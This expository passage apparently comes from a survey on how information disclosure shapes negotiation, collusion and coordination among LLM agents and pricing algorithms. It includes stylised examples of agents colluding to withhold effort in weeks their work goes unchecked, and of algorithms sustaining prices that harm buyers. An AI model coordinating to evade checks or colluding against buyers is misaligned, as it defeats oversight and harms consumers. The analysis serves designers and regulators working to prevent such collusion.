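With ten resources, all ten models proposed better trades under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure, and nine achieved higher gains. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the test used only 12 markets, and six of those were copies of the other six with the resource names swapped.

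Exact figures also prevented Claude Sonnet 5 from trying to accept loss-making prices. In 90 bargaining negotiations at each level of disclosure, it tried to do so eight times under the least disclosure, five times under coarse disclosure, and never under full disclosure.

Agents can make up for missing information by talking. When Erdogan and colleagues extended trade negotiations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when it knew only its own values and by 2.8 points when it knew everyone's. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, likewise found that nine models could negotiate well when only the buyer knew the state of demand. They reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible gain before losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and lost 21 to 34 percent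 of the possible gain to delay, depending on how patient the parties were.

A designer can also give the exact values to a mediator with no stake in the trade. In one test, Erdogan and colleagues told a third copy of the model to propose the trade with the highest total gain, which each agent could then accept or reject. With exact values, all four models tested came close to the maximum total gain. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, full disclosure produced lower gains than coarse disclosure.

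Adding the mediator changed the goal, prompt and procedure as well as who held the information, so the test can't show how much each change contributed. A mediator also needs good data. When only rankings or less information was available, the agents did better by negotiating directly, since they could learn about each other as they talked.

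## Telling agents about demand and about choices they did not try

Agents that negotiate can use information about the other side's values, but a seller that posts one price for everyone has more use for knowing whether demand is high or low today. A platform that sees orders from the whole market often knows this before any single seller does. After each round, the platform can also tell a seller what it would have earned at other prices. Both kinds of information help a seller make better decisions, but either can push prices up or down.

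### Why a boom tempts sellers to cheat

Suppose two sellers with no costs set prices. All the buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The number of units they want is 10 minus the price in a boom and 6 minus the price in a slump. Booms and slumps are equally likely in every round, whatever happened before. In a single round, the sellers would undercut each other until the price reached zero. Under grim trigger, the price stays at zero once either seller cheats, so a cheat earns nothing after the round in which it cheats.

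If the sellers know the level of demand, they do best together by charging 5 in a boom, for a combined profit of 25, and 3 in a slump, for a combined profit of 9. Each gets half, an average of 8.5 a round. A seller who slightly undercuts the other takes the other half as well, which is worth 4.5 in a slump but 12.5 in a boom. The punishment costs 8.5 in every later round in both cases, because today's demand doesn't affect tomorrow's. Collusion at these prices therefore survives a boom only if

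12.5 ≤ 8.5δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.60.

If the sellers can't see demand, they have to charge the same price in booms and slumps. Their best joint price is 4, which earns each of them 8 on average. A seller who undercuts gains 8 once and loses 8 in every later round, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain that price.

In 1986, the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed that sellers who are too impatient to charge the monopoly price in a boom can still collude by lowering the boom price until cheating is no longer profitable. At δ = 0.55, the sellers in the example can charge only 1.7 in a boom, less than the 3 they charge in a slump. Each earns an average of 5.8 a round, compared with 8 if neither knew the level of demand.

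A designer could therefore help buyers by announcing demand, but only if the sellers' patience falls within a narrow range. Once δ reaches 0.6, the announcement lets them charge the monopoly price in both booms and slumps. With ten sellers, the corresponding range is 0.90 to 0.93. Sellers who reprice every day are likely to be more patient than that.

### An intermediary that hides booms

The announcement doesn't have to be complete. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies what an intermediary would tell sellers if it aimed to maximise their collusive profit. Only the intermediary sees demand, and everyone knows the rule it uses to decide what to report.

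The best rule is upper censorship. The intermediary reveals the exact level of demand when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise reports only that it is above the cutoff. Revealing low demand lets the sellers lower their price when a high one would lose too many sales. Hiding high demand keeps them from learning when cheating would be most profitable.

Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, work out the version with two levels of demand. The intermediary reports "high" in every boom and in some slumps, so sellers who get that report can't be sure of a boom. At δ = 0.55, the paper's formulas imply that it should report "high" in about a third of slumps. After a "high" report, sellers expect demand of 9 minus the price, compared with 10 minus the price in a boom. They charge 4.5, and cheating is just barely unprofitable.

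| What the sellers know | Discount factor | Boom price | Slump price | Sellers' combined profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about demand | 0.5 or more | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| The level of demand | 0.55 | 1.7 | 3 | 11.6 | 19.5 |
| The level of demand | 0.6 or more | 5 | 3 | 17 | 8.5 |
| A censored report | 0.55 | 4.5 | 3 or 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 |

The profits and buyers' gains are averages over booms and slumps. At δ = 0.55, sellers earn 42 percent more under the censored report than under full disclosure, and buyers gain less than half as much. When the intermediary reports a slump as "high", the sellers charge more than a monopolist who knew about the slump would.

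In the general model, buyers pay at least as much at every level of demand as they would under full disclosure. Prices are also unusually rigid, staying at one high level when demand is normal or high and varying only when it is low. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that this pattern could help authorities detect collusion.

A designer who has the same data and wants to help buyers would use a different rule. If demand is linear, as it is here, the best rule tells sellers only whether demand is above or below a cutoff, which is set so that sellers must cut the price when they learn that demand is high. This assumes the sellers collude as profitably as they can, whatever the rule.

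### When better forecasts help buyers

In earlier models, more accurate demand forecasts could benefit buyers because sellers saw the whole forecast, which forced moderately patient sellers to cut prices in booms. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, the intermediary withholds the information that would force these cuts. The sellers then price like a monopolist who knows only what the intermediary has reported, so the effect of a better forecast on buyers depends on whether they gain when a monopolist is better informed.

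If the forecast is about the level of demand, buyers lose, because a monopolist who can see demand raises the price when they want to buy the most. In the example, a monopolist who can't see demand charges 4, and buyers gain 10 on average. One who can see it charges 5 in a boom and 3 in a slump, and buyers gain 8.5 on average.

If the forecast is about a cost that all sellers share, buyers gain. Suppose demand is always 10 minus the price, and each unit costs either 0 or 4 to make, with equal probability. A monopolist who doesn't know the cost charges 6, which gives a consumer surplus of 8. A monopolist who knows the cost charges 5 when it is 0 and 7 when it is 4. Average consumer surplus is then 8.5, because buyers can buy more when the good is cheap to make.

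Sugaya and Wolitzky prove both results for linear demand, provided the sellers are patient enough to collude at all. So a regulator assessing a shared forecasting service should ask what it forecasts as well as how accurate it is. If the sellers' products differ and demand is linear, however, full disclosure earns them the most, so the intermediary has no reason to hide booms. Sugaya and Wolitzky think their main model fits RealPage fairly well, but they have no direct evidence that the company withheld data to stop landlords from undercutting its recommendations.

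### Q-learning sellers reversed the prediction

These results describe the most profitable collusion sellers could sustain, which learning algorithms may not reach. Wang and Ye tested the same market with pairs of Q-learners. Each algorithm chose among 11 prices from 0 to 5. It could base its choice on both sellers' last prices and, if the rule provided a report, the current and previous reports. Demand was again either 10 minus the price or 6 minus the price.

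Wang and Ye compared no disclosure, full disclosure and censorship at 50 discount factors from 0.50 to 0.99. For censorship, they tried nine probabilities of reporting a slump truthfully. They ran 1,000 simulations of each combination. Each run ended once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds.

Theory predicts that sellers in this market earn more without demand information if δ is below about 0.59, and more with it if δ is higher. Contrary to this prediction, impatient algorithms (those with low δ) earned more with full disclosure, and patient ones earned more with none.

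The reversal is more surprising at δ = 0.5 than for patient sellers, because it departs much further from the theory. At δ = 0.5, theory predicts a combined profit of 16 without disclosure and only 9 with it. For patient sellers, the predicted advantage of full disclosure is only 6 percent (17 compared with 16), so a small flaw in the algorithms' learning could eliminate it.

With the right probability of truthful reports, censorship earned the algorithms more than full disclosure at every discount factor. Theory predicts this only for discount factors below 0.6, since above that level sellers can already collude fully with complete information. Among patient algorithms, the best probability also fell as the discount factor increased, whereas theory predicts that it should rise.

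Wang and Ye attribute the reversal to the way Q-learning works, but they don't identify the mechanism. They found the reversal again in a second market with differentiated products and a different form of demand, so it doesn't depend on the first market's linear demand. An earlier study by Ye, *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), may help explain it. When both Q-learners could see demand, they kept prices fairly high in slumps but cut them almost to the competitive level in booms. If patient algorithms make these cuts even when they don't need to, hiding demand would raise their profits. When only one algorithm could see demand, the pattern of price cuts in booms no longer held.

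The size of the learning problem may also matter. Full disclosure gives each algorithm 484 situations to learn about, compared with 121 under no disclosure. A useful control would give the algorithms a meaningless report, such as the result of a coin toss, to add situations without adding information about demand.

Wang and Ye warn that restricting the information intermediaries share could strengthen collusion among patient algorithms. Their simulations justify testing a restriction before adopting it, but cover only pairs of Q-learners after very long training. The simulations also measure profits, and a rule that raises profits doesn't always hurt buyers by the same amount.

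### Learning only from the price you charged

The algorithms in those simulations updated their estimate only for the price they had just charged. An agent that knows demand, its own costs and its rival's price could also calculate what every other price would have earned. This counterfactual feedback can change where prices settle, even among algorithms that can't make threats.

Suppose two sellers can each charge only 8 or 6, and each unit costs them 2. A single buyer takes one unit from the cheaper seller, choosing at random if the prices are equal. The table shows a seller's average profit.

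| Own price | Rival charges 8 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |

Charging 6 earns more than charging 8 whatever the rival does. But suppose both algorithms have learned from rounds in which they happened to charge the same price, so they estimate that charging 8 earns 3 and charging 6 earns 2. Both now charge 8 and earn 3, which confirms their estimate for 8. Their estimate for 6 is now too low, because charging 6 against a rival at 8 would earn 4, but they don't correct it because neither of them charges 6.

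An occasional trial of the lower price isn't enough to fix this. If each result moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit just earned, one trial raises the lower price's estimate from 2 to 2.2, which is still below 3. The lower price looks better only after seven such trials, all made while the rival is still charging 8.

With counterfactual feedback, both algorithms update the estimate for 6 in every round, even while they charge 8. After seven rounds that estimate passes 3, and both switch to 6. The feedback then shows that a seller charging 8 would earn nothing, so the estimate for 8 falls quickly and the algorithms don't go back to 8.

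Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found the same difference with 100 possible prices. Each unit cost 2, buyers would pay up to 10, and the competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13. The algorithms were set to maximize only current profit and had no memory of past prices, so they could not use a strategy of punishing price cuts. In 100 runs where they learned only from their own results, prices settled at a median of 8.34 and never below 5.06. When they also learned what profit every untried price would have earned, all 100 runs ended at 2.13 after about 105 rounds.

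The starting estimates help explain how the first group reached such high prices. Asker and colleagues set them above any profit the algorithms could earn, a standard way to make them explore. Every price earned less than its estimate at first, so the algorithms kept switching prices and lowering their estimates one at a time. Eventually both chose the same high price. If half the market at that price earned more than their estimates for all other prices, both stayed there. Slightly undercutting the rival would nearly have doubled a seller's profit, but the estimates for lower prices had already fallen too far for either algorithm to try them again.

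Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found that algorithms learning only from their own results settled on prices above the competitive level less often when there were more sellers. They did so in every run with two sellers, 72 percent of runs with three, 20 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten.

Random experiments helped less. In the version with the most experimentation, two sellers were still choosing prices at random about 40 percent of the time after 10,000 rounds. Once the experiments stopped and prices settled, the median price was 4.15, about twice the competitive price.

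### Partial feedback and patient sellers

Full counterfactual feedback requires a lot of data, and it reveals the rival's price. Asker and colleagues also tested a version that used only the seller's own sales and the fact that buyers don't buy more when the price rises. Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 2 charges 6 and sells one unit, earning 4. At a price of 8, it would have sold at most one unit and earned at most 6, so the algorithm lowers any higher estimate of the profit at that price. At a price of 5, it would have sold at least one unit and earned at least 3, so the algorithm raises any lower estimate.

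For short-sighted sellers, this rule was almost as good as full feedback. The median price was again 2.13, and the highest was 3.84. A designer could therefore correct much of the mistake without showing sellers their rivals' prices.

Patient sellers are harder to keep competitive. In a second set of simulations, Asker and colleagues gave the algorithms a discount factor of 0.95 and let them see both sellers' prices from the previous period.

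| What the algorithm learns from | Median price, short-sighted sellers | Median price, patient sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own result | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Its own result and the fact that demand slopes down | 2.13 | 7.50 |
| What every price would have earned | 2.13 | 6.25 |
| *Highest competitive price* | 2.13 | 2.51 |

Counterfactual feedback still lowered prices, but no longer to the competitive level. From it, a patient seller learns exactly what a price cut would have earned in the current round, but not what would have happened afterwards. The algorithm has to estimate that itself, for situations it rarely or never visits. If those estimates are low enough, a price cut looks unprofitable, just as it would if the rival had threatened a price war. Adding a third seller lowered the median price from 6.25 to 3.34 with full feedback, but only from 10.00 to 9.17 without it.

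Researchers disagree about how often real agents face this problem. Asker and colleagues argue that even a simple shopkeeper can infer something about sales at other prices, so real algorithms probably fall between the two extremes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, concludes that a model in which agents see only their own result best describes pricing in practice. Both could be right about different markets, since seeing a rival's price is much more useful to a seller who also knows the demand curve.

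### Telling bidders what would have won

An auctioneer can more easily tell agents what their other bids would have earned, because the rules of the auction determine it. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learners competing in a million auctions for an item worth 1 to each, with bids allowed from 0.05 to 0.95. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, competitive bidders would bid 0.90 or 0.95. When the algorithms learned only from their own results, the auctioneer's revenue averaged 0.24.

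Banchio and Skrzypacz then told the bidding algorithms after each auction what the lowest winning bid would have been. The algorithms used this to update their estimates for every bid, and revenue rose to near the competitive level.

Without the feedback, bids can rise but tend to fall back. Suppose both algorithms bid 0.3, so each wins half the auctions and earns 0.35 on average. One finds that bidding 0.4 wins every time and earns 0.6. The other starts losing, tries other bids and eventually also settles on 0.4. Each now earns only 0.3, less than the 0.35 it still estimates for a bid of 0.3, so both return to the lower bid. With the feedback, each algorithm can calculate that a bid of 0.3 would lose to a rival bidding 0.4. Its estimate for 0.3 falls towards zero, and it has no reason to return to that bid.

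The auctioneer could also switch to a second-price auction, where the winner pays the losing bid. Revenue in that auction reached 0.95 without any extra feedback. The winner has no reason to lower its bid to just above the rival's, so the bidders are less likely to both end up bidding low.

When Google moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019, it began telling bidders the minimum bid they would have needed to win. The simulations suggest that this can raise revenue, but Banchio and Skrzypacz caution that it could backfire if bidders' algorithms remember recent bids. They could, for example, use the information to take turns winning.

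### Less detailed data for advertisers

Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, studied bidders with that kind of memory. They simulated three Q-learners competing for two advertising slots on a search page, one that received five clicks and one that received two. A click was worth 3 to one advertiser, 2 to another and 1 to the third. The highest bidder got the better slot, and each winner paid the next-highest bid for every click.

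With full information, the algorithms saw all the bids from the previous round, which they could use to choose their next bid and to calculate what each alternative would have earned. With limited information, each saw only its own reward. Hiding the bids raised the platform's revenue by 22 percent. The algorithms generally bid below the competitive benchmark, especially when they had more data.

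Decarolis and colleagues found that an advertiser that won a slot tended to bid lower when it could see the other bids. In this kind of auction, the second-highest bid sets the price of the top slot, so a lower bid also saves money for the advertiser above.

This seems to contradict the result from the first-price auctions, where revealing the winning bid raised revenue. The payment rules and the bidders' values differ, but so does how the algorithms could use the information. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave counterfactual feedback to algorithms with no memory. Decarolis and colleagues changed both feedback and memory at once. Asker and colleagues studied patient sellers that could see past prices in both versions, and adding counterfactual feedback lowered their prices. These results would all make sense if counterfactual feedback makes algorithms compete harder, while a record of rivals' choices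 helps them hold back. Testing feedback and memory separately in the same auction would show whether that is right.

What the platform should reveal also depends on its objective. Payments only move money between the advertisers and the platform, so total welfare depends on who gets which slot. It is 19 if the advertiser with the highest value gets the top slot and the one with the second-highest value gets the next, and 16 if they swap places. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, found that more information generally led to a better allocation and higher profits for advertisers, but lower revenue for the auctioneer. A platform that cares about revenue therefore has a reason to hide data that would increase total welfare.

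Search platforms have differed in how much they tell advertisers. Yahoo used to show them all the bids, while Google keeps bids private. In September 2020, Google also stopped reporting searches that too few people had made. Industry specialists estimated that this would hide at least 20 percent of search terms from advertisers. Google said it made the change to protect users' privacy. The simulations show that a platform could profit from such a change, but not whether revenue was also a reason for Google's decision.

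A platform can also use the data itself. Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, find that platforms do better by selling advertisers a bidding service than by selling them the data, and that platforms can use their superior information to increase revenue at the expense of independent advertisers.

### Newer algorithms and language models

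The simulations by Asker and colleagues and by Banchio and Skrzypacz are now mainly of historical interest, because they used basic Q-learners. Later work has changed how we should interpret the high prices and low bids these simulations produced.

First, these outcomes may not last. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) studies algorithms that, like these, update only the estimate for the action they took, and its subtitle describes their collusion as "Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall". The eventual collapse of collusion matters less to buyers if it takes longer than the market lasts.

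*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that Q-learners without memory collude less when they don't change their prices at the same time. If two sellers stuck at a low price can move together, they can both try a high price and find that it earns more. If only one can move, it loses its buyers when it tries the high price and learns that the high price earns less. A platform could therefore make this kind of collusion harder by staggering price changes, without altering what sellers know.

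*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes the high prices to statistical mistakes that Q-learning makes when it has only partial feedback. In the two-price example, the algorithm compares a current estimate for 8 with an old one for 6 as though the rival had behaved the same way throughout. Better algorithms can avoid this mistake even when they learn only from their own profits. Most did so in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, though more slowly. The exception was UCB, a common algorithm, which stayed near the price ceiling when it competed against a copy of itself, even after 10 million rounds.

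LLM agents are less likely to make this mistake, because they already know that lower prices usually attract buyers. But the GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' study still kept prices high when they worried about price wars. *How language model agents reshape price competition* also notes that an LLM agent may pass up a profitable price cut because it expects its rival to charge less in future. Telling such an agent what a lower price would have earned last round might not change its decision, because it is considering how the rival would respond next round.

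## Public announcements, private messages and common knowledge

To predict how a rival will respond, an agent has to consider what the rival knows. If a platform publicly tells all sellers that demand is high, each can act on the news and expect the others to do the same. If the platform instead tells each seller privately, and none of them knows who else has heard, they have the same information but less reason to act together.

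### How sure an agent has to be

Suppose a designer checks two agents' work in half of all weeks, chosen at random. If both agents withhold effort in an unchecked week, each gains 1. An agent that withholds alone loses 2, because its output looks poor next to the other's. In a checked week, an agent that withholds always loses 2. If an agent knows the week is unchecked and thinks the other will withhold with probability *p*, its expected gain from withholding is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds.

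If the designer tells both agents in a shared channel that a week's work will go unchecked, that fact becomes common knowledge. It is then an equilibrium for both to withhold effort, but also for both to work, so the announcement makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose the designer sends private notes instead, and each agent has a 60 percent chance of receiving one. An agent with a note is certain that the week is unchecked, but only 60 percent sure that the other agent knows. An agent without a note thinks a check is likely and works. Since 60 percent is less than two-thirds, the agent with a note works too. If the notes arrived 90 percent of the time, the agents could collude.

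### The e-mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that automatically confirming each message can make things worse instead of removing such doubts. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) explains the result with two generals planning an attack, and the same reasoning applies to our two agents.

Suppose only agent A learns whether the week is unchecked. If it is, A's software e-mails B, B's software confirms, A's software confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost.

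- If B receives nothing, either the week is checked (a 50 percent chance) or the first e-mail got lost (5 percent). B is therefore 91 percent sure of a check, and works.
- If A receives no confirmation, either its e-mail got lost (10 percent) or B's reply did (9 percent). A is therefore 53 percent sure that B heard nothing and will work, so A works too.
- If B receives the first e-mail but nothing more, it faces the same odds about its own reply. It is 53 percent sure that A received no confirmation and will work, so B works.

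The same step applies after any number of messages. After 20 have arrived, both agents know the week is unchecked, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet both still work. More reliable e-mail doesn't help them, because an agent that gets no reply always thinks its last message was more likely lost than not.

A single e-mail without confirmations works better than one followed by endless confirmations. A is then 90 percent sure that B has heard, so withholding together is an equilibrium, and it succeeds in 90 percent of unchecked weeks. Morris and Shin explain the difference using common *p*-belief, a looser version of common knowledge in which agents need to be only at least *p* sure at each level, not certain. The single e-mail creates common 90 percent belief when it arrives, while the endless confirmations never create even common 50 percent belief.

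*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) shows that the problem also arises with more realistic timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. A designer who briefs agents in overlapping groups may therefore inform every agent without making the news common knowledge.

Uncertain timing can cause the same problem even when every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second, with equal probability, and the agents have no shared clock. An agent that starts withholding when there is only an even chance that the other has started would lose 0.5 on average, so each plans to wait until it is sure the other has started, and neither ever starts.

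### Why teams need less certainty

These obstacles affect self-interested agents more than agents that share a goal. Suppose two teammates would each gain 1 by switching to a new procedure together, but both lose 2 if only one switches. Staying with the old procedure is also risky, because the other teammate may switch. If *p* is the probability that the other switches, switching is worthwhile when *p* − 2(1 − *p*) is greater than −2*p*, so *p* needs to be above only 40 percent.

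Morris and Shin show that a threshold below 50 percent makes a large difference. If the new procedure is worth adopting 95 percent of the time, their formula implies that the teammates have an equilibrium in which they switch together at least 85 percent of the time, however badly their messages work. Agents that reliably follow rules need even less, because a designer can tell A to switch when it learns the news and B to switch when it receives the first e-mail. Later confirmations do no harm.

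Unreliable private messages can therefore obstruct collusion while leaving useful teamwork mostly intact. With LLM agents, this effect depends on whether they follow the designer's rule or weigh their own gains each time, which can vary with the prompt and the model.

### Small private doubts

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found that uncertainty about payoffs can have the same effect as lost e-mails. In their model, called a global game, each agent receives a slightly inaccurate private signal of the payoffs.

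Suppose the gain from withholding together is *g*, and withholding alone yields *g* − 3. With *g* = 1, these are the earlier payoffs. If *g* is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 3, the agents can either both work or both withhold. Now suppose each agent sees only its own estimate of *g*, with a tiny error. An agent whose estimate is just above 0 would withhold only if it were almost certain that the other would too. It thinks there is an even chance that the other's estimate is lower, so it works. An agent with a slightly higher estimate can infer this, so it works too.

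This reasoning continues until an even chance is enough, at *g* − 3/2 = 0, or *g* = 1.5. The same argument works downwards from 3, where an agent would withhold even if no other agent did. The only remaining equilibrium is for agents to work if their estimate is below 1.5 and withhold if it is above.

Private doubt therefore helps the designer when the gain from colluding is small and hurts when it is large. At *g* = 1, it rules out withholding, which a public announcement would allow. At *g* = 2, it rules out working, which agents might have kept doing if *g* were common knowledge.

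Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested this kind of game in 25 sessions with 15 students each. Students chose between a safe payoff and a risky option that paid *Y* if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. *Y* ranged from 10 to 90. The number of students needed fell as *Y* rose, and in the main version it was eight when *Y* was 50. In 13 sessions everyone saw *Y*, while in the other 12 each student saw a private figure that could be up to 10 too high or too low.

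Nearly all the students chose the risky option only when *Y* was high enough. The table shows the approximate value of *Y* at which that option began to succeed in the main version.

| Safe payoff | Public information | Private information | Theory for private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 41.8 |
| 50 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 66.0 |

Across all versions, public information lowered this threshold by about 2.5, making success about 3 percentage points more likely. It did not make behaviour more erratic, although theory allows many more outcomes when everyone sees *Y*. The published article, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), likewise reports only small differences.

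The theory predicts the effect of higher stakes better than it predicts the exact thresholds. With a safe payoff of 50, students took the risk at much lower values than the theory implies. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, also found that when players' payoffs differ, a simpler rule predicts choices better. Under this rule, players treat every possible share of the others joining as equally likely.

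### A public number as a target

Even when everyone knows that several outcomes are possible, agents have to settle on one. A focal point is an option that stands out enough for each agent to expect the others to choose it. In the four-agent game described earlier, a public list naming the two contributors would create a focal point. Private notes would work less well unless each agent could be confident that all the notes named the same two.

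A public number can also help sellers collude. In the two-seller market, the competitive price is 4 and the cartel price is 6. Suppose a regulator caps the price at 5 to protect buyers. Sellers competing at 4 now have an obvious higher price to aim for. The table shows how patient they must be to sustain different targets with grim trigger.

| Target price | Each sells | Each earns | Discount factor needed |
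|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.75 | 16.9 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.53 |

A cap of 5 still keeps prices lower if sellers would otherwise reach 6. It raises prices only if they would have competed without it. Sellers can collude more easily at a lower cap because they gain less by undercutting each other.

Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, found evidence of this effect in the American credit card market of the 1980s, when many states capped interest rates. An earlier version of the paper reports that well over half of card issuers charged exactly the maximum. That alone doesn't show collusion, since an issuer that wanted to charge more would also stop at the cap. Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to separate issuers held down by the cap from those that could have charged less under competition.

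They concluded that tacit collusion at the caps was common in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain as the market became national. In the earlier version, collusion was less likely where caps were higher, as in the two-seller example, and more likely where a few issuers dominated the market.

Laboratory experiments haven't reproduced the effect. Engelmann and Normann (2009), in *Price ceilings as focal points*, found no support for it. *Collusion through price ceilings* describes a later experiment designed to make the effect as likely as possible, but collusion was as rare with a cap as without one. Experimenters know the sellers' costs, so they can identify collusion more reliably than Knittel and Stango could. But students in a short experiment lack the years of shared experience that card issuers had.

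*Sunspots in Global Games* explains that, in theory, a public signal unrelated to payoffs can steer agents when a game has several equilibria, but not when private doubts have left only one. For LLM sellers, a recommended price, a cap or an example price in a shared prompt could steer agents in the same way. The LLM agents described earlier stayed at a price ceiling, but we can't tell whether the ceiling steered them this way, because it was also the most profitable joint price.

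### Relying too much on a public forecast

Public information can also reduce welfare without collusion. In 2002 Morris and Shin studied agents that want to be right but also want to match each other. Such agents give a public forecast too much weight, because it helps them predict what the others will do.

Suppose many agents reserve computing capacity for tomorrow. Each has a private estimate of demand, with an error variance of 1, and all see the same public forecast. An agent that cared only about accuracy would weight the two sources by their precision (1 divided by the variance). In Morris and Shin's model, agents that put a weight *r* on matching the others multiply the weight on their private estimate by 1 − *r*. The rewards for matching cancel out across the group, so the designer cares only about accuracy. The table uses *r* = ¾.

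| Variance of public forecast | Weight on public forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 1.00 |
| 16 | 20% | 1.28 |
| 8 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |

Private errors mostly cancel out across the group, but an error in the public forecast pushes every agent the same way. In this example, publishing a forecast makes the agents less accurate unless its variance is below 2.

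The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model usually supports transparency. Making a public forecast more precise does harm only if the forecast starts out less than one-eighth as precise as the private estimates, as in the step from 16 to 8 in the table. Svensson thought this unlikely for central banks, which often know more than the firms they inform. A designer who already publishes a forecast should therefore usually improve it, but one who has not yet published and has only a very rough forecast may do better to withhold it.

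People may also rely on public signals less than the model assumes. In experiments from an earlier working paper by Heinemann, people kept using their private signals even when their only aim was to match each other. If agents think only two steps ahead about each other, more precise public signals always raise welfare, but more precise private signals can lower it when coordination is socially valuable.

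### Messages that break up a joint action

A designer can deliberately create the kind of doubts that arose by accident in the e-mail game and kept its agents from coordinating. Li, Song and Zhao (2022), in *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, study a regime-change game, in which many agents decide whether to attack an existing arrangement that falls if enough of them join. The designer wants to protect the arrangement and assumes that the agents will attack whenever their information makes a joint attack possible.

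Suppose sellers are considering a boycott of a platform rule that protects buyers. In 25 percent of cases the rule is firm and would survive any boycott. In the rest it is weak and falls if more than half the sellers join. Each seller gains 1 by joining a successful boycott and loses 2 by joining a failed one. A seller who expects all the others to join therefore gains on average by joining if the chance that the rule is weak is above two-thirds. Without further information, that chance is 75 percent, so they could all join.

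With public messages, the designer could announce "firm" whenever the rule is firm and sometimes when it is weak. Sellers know this policy, so the announcement deters them only if the rule is weak in less than two-thirds of the cases where they hear "firm". The designer can therefore deter them in at most two-thirds of the weak cases.

Private messages can protect the rule in every case. When the rule is weak, the designer sends "firm" to a random 60 percent of sellers and "weak" to the other 40 percent. A seller who receives "firm" is only 64 percent sure that the rule is weak, so it stays out of the boycott. A seller who receives "weak" knows that the rule could fall but also that 60 percent of the others will stay out, so the boycott can't reach half and nobody joins.

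Li and colleagues extend this to many levels of strength. Under their best policy, some agents learn the true level while others receive a message suggesting a slightly higher one. The strongest levels protect those just below them, which protect the next ones down. Public messages always do worse. As arrangements that can survive any attack become very rare, public messages stop working, but private ones can still protect many weaker arrangements.

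The method depends on agents not comparing messages. If the sellers who received "weak" could prove it to the rest, they could make the rule's weakness common knowledge and organise the boycott. A side channel like the one in the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues could undo the policy if agents believed what they heard through it. The designer must also be willing to send some agents misleading messages. Li and colleagues apply their model to authoritarian governments that try to prevent protests, so the policy can be used against opposition that deserves to succeed as well as against cartels.

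### What talk adds

Competitors who can talk can agree on a plan that everyone has seen instead of guessing what the others will do. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, measured the effect of communication in markets with two to eight sellers. The seller with the lowest price won all 300 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 100, and production cost nothing. The sellers first played without communication, then with a one-minute group chat before each round. There were six groups for each market size.

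| Number of sellers | Price without chat | Price with chat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Prices rose in all 24 groups when sellers could chat, although chat didn't change the profit from undercutting and no agreement was binding. Prices rose most in groups of four sellers. Pairs could already keep prices fairly high without talking, and larger groups found it harder to stick to an agreement.

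The effect also persisted after the chat was removed. In another six groups of four, sellers chatted in the first half but couldn't in the second. Their average price in the second half was 67.0, compared with 6.0 for groups that hadn't yet talked. Sellers who never talked in either half stayed near the competitive price, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. Closing a channel after finding a cartel may therefore leave the shared plan in place.

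In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thöni compared the effects of letting firms talk with the effects of showing them data about their rivals. Each group had three firms, and each firm could sell in three markets, including its home market. In 38 of the 100 groups, the firms had one three-minute chat after round 10 of 20. The data also varied, with firms in some groups seeing how much each rival had sold in each market and firms in others seeing only totals. The competitive price was 20 and the cartel price was 38.

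| Average price, rounds 11–20 | No chat | One chat |
|---|---|---|
| Only totals shown | 21.8 | 33.8 |
| Each rival's sales shown | 23.7 | 34.1 |

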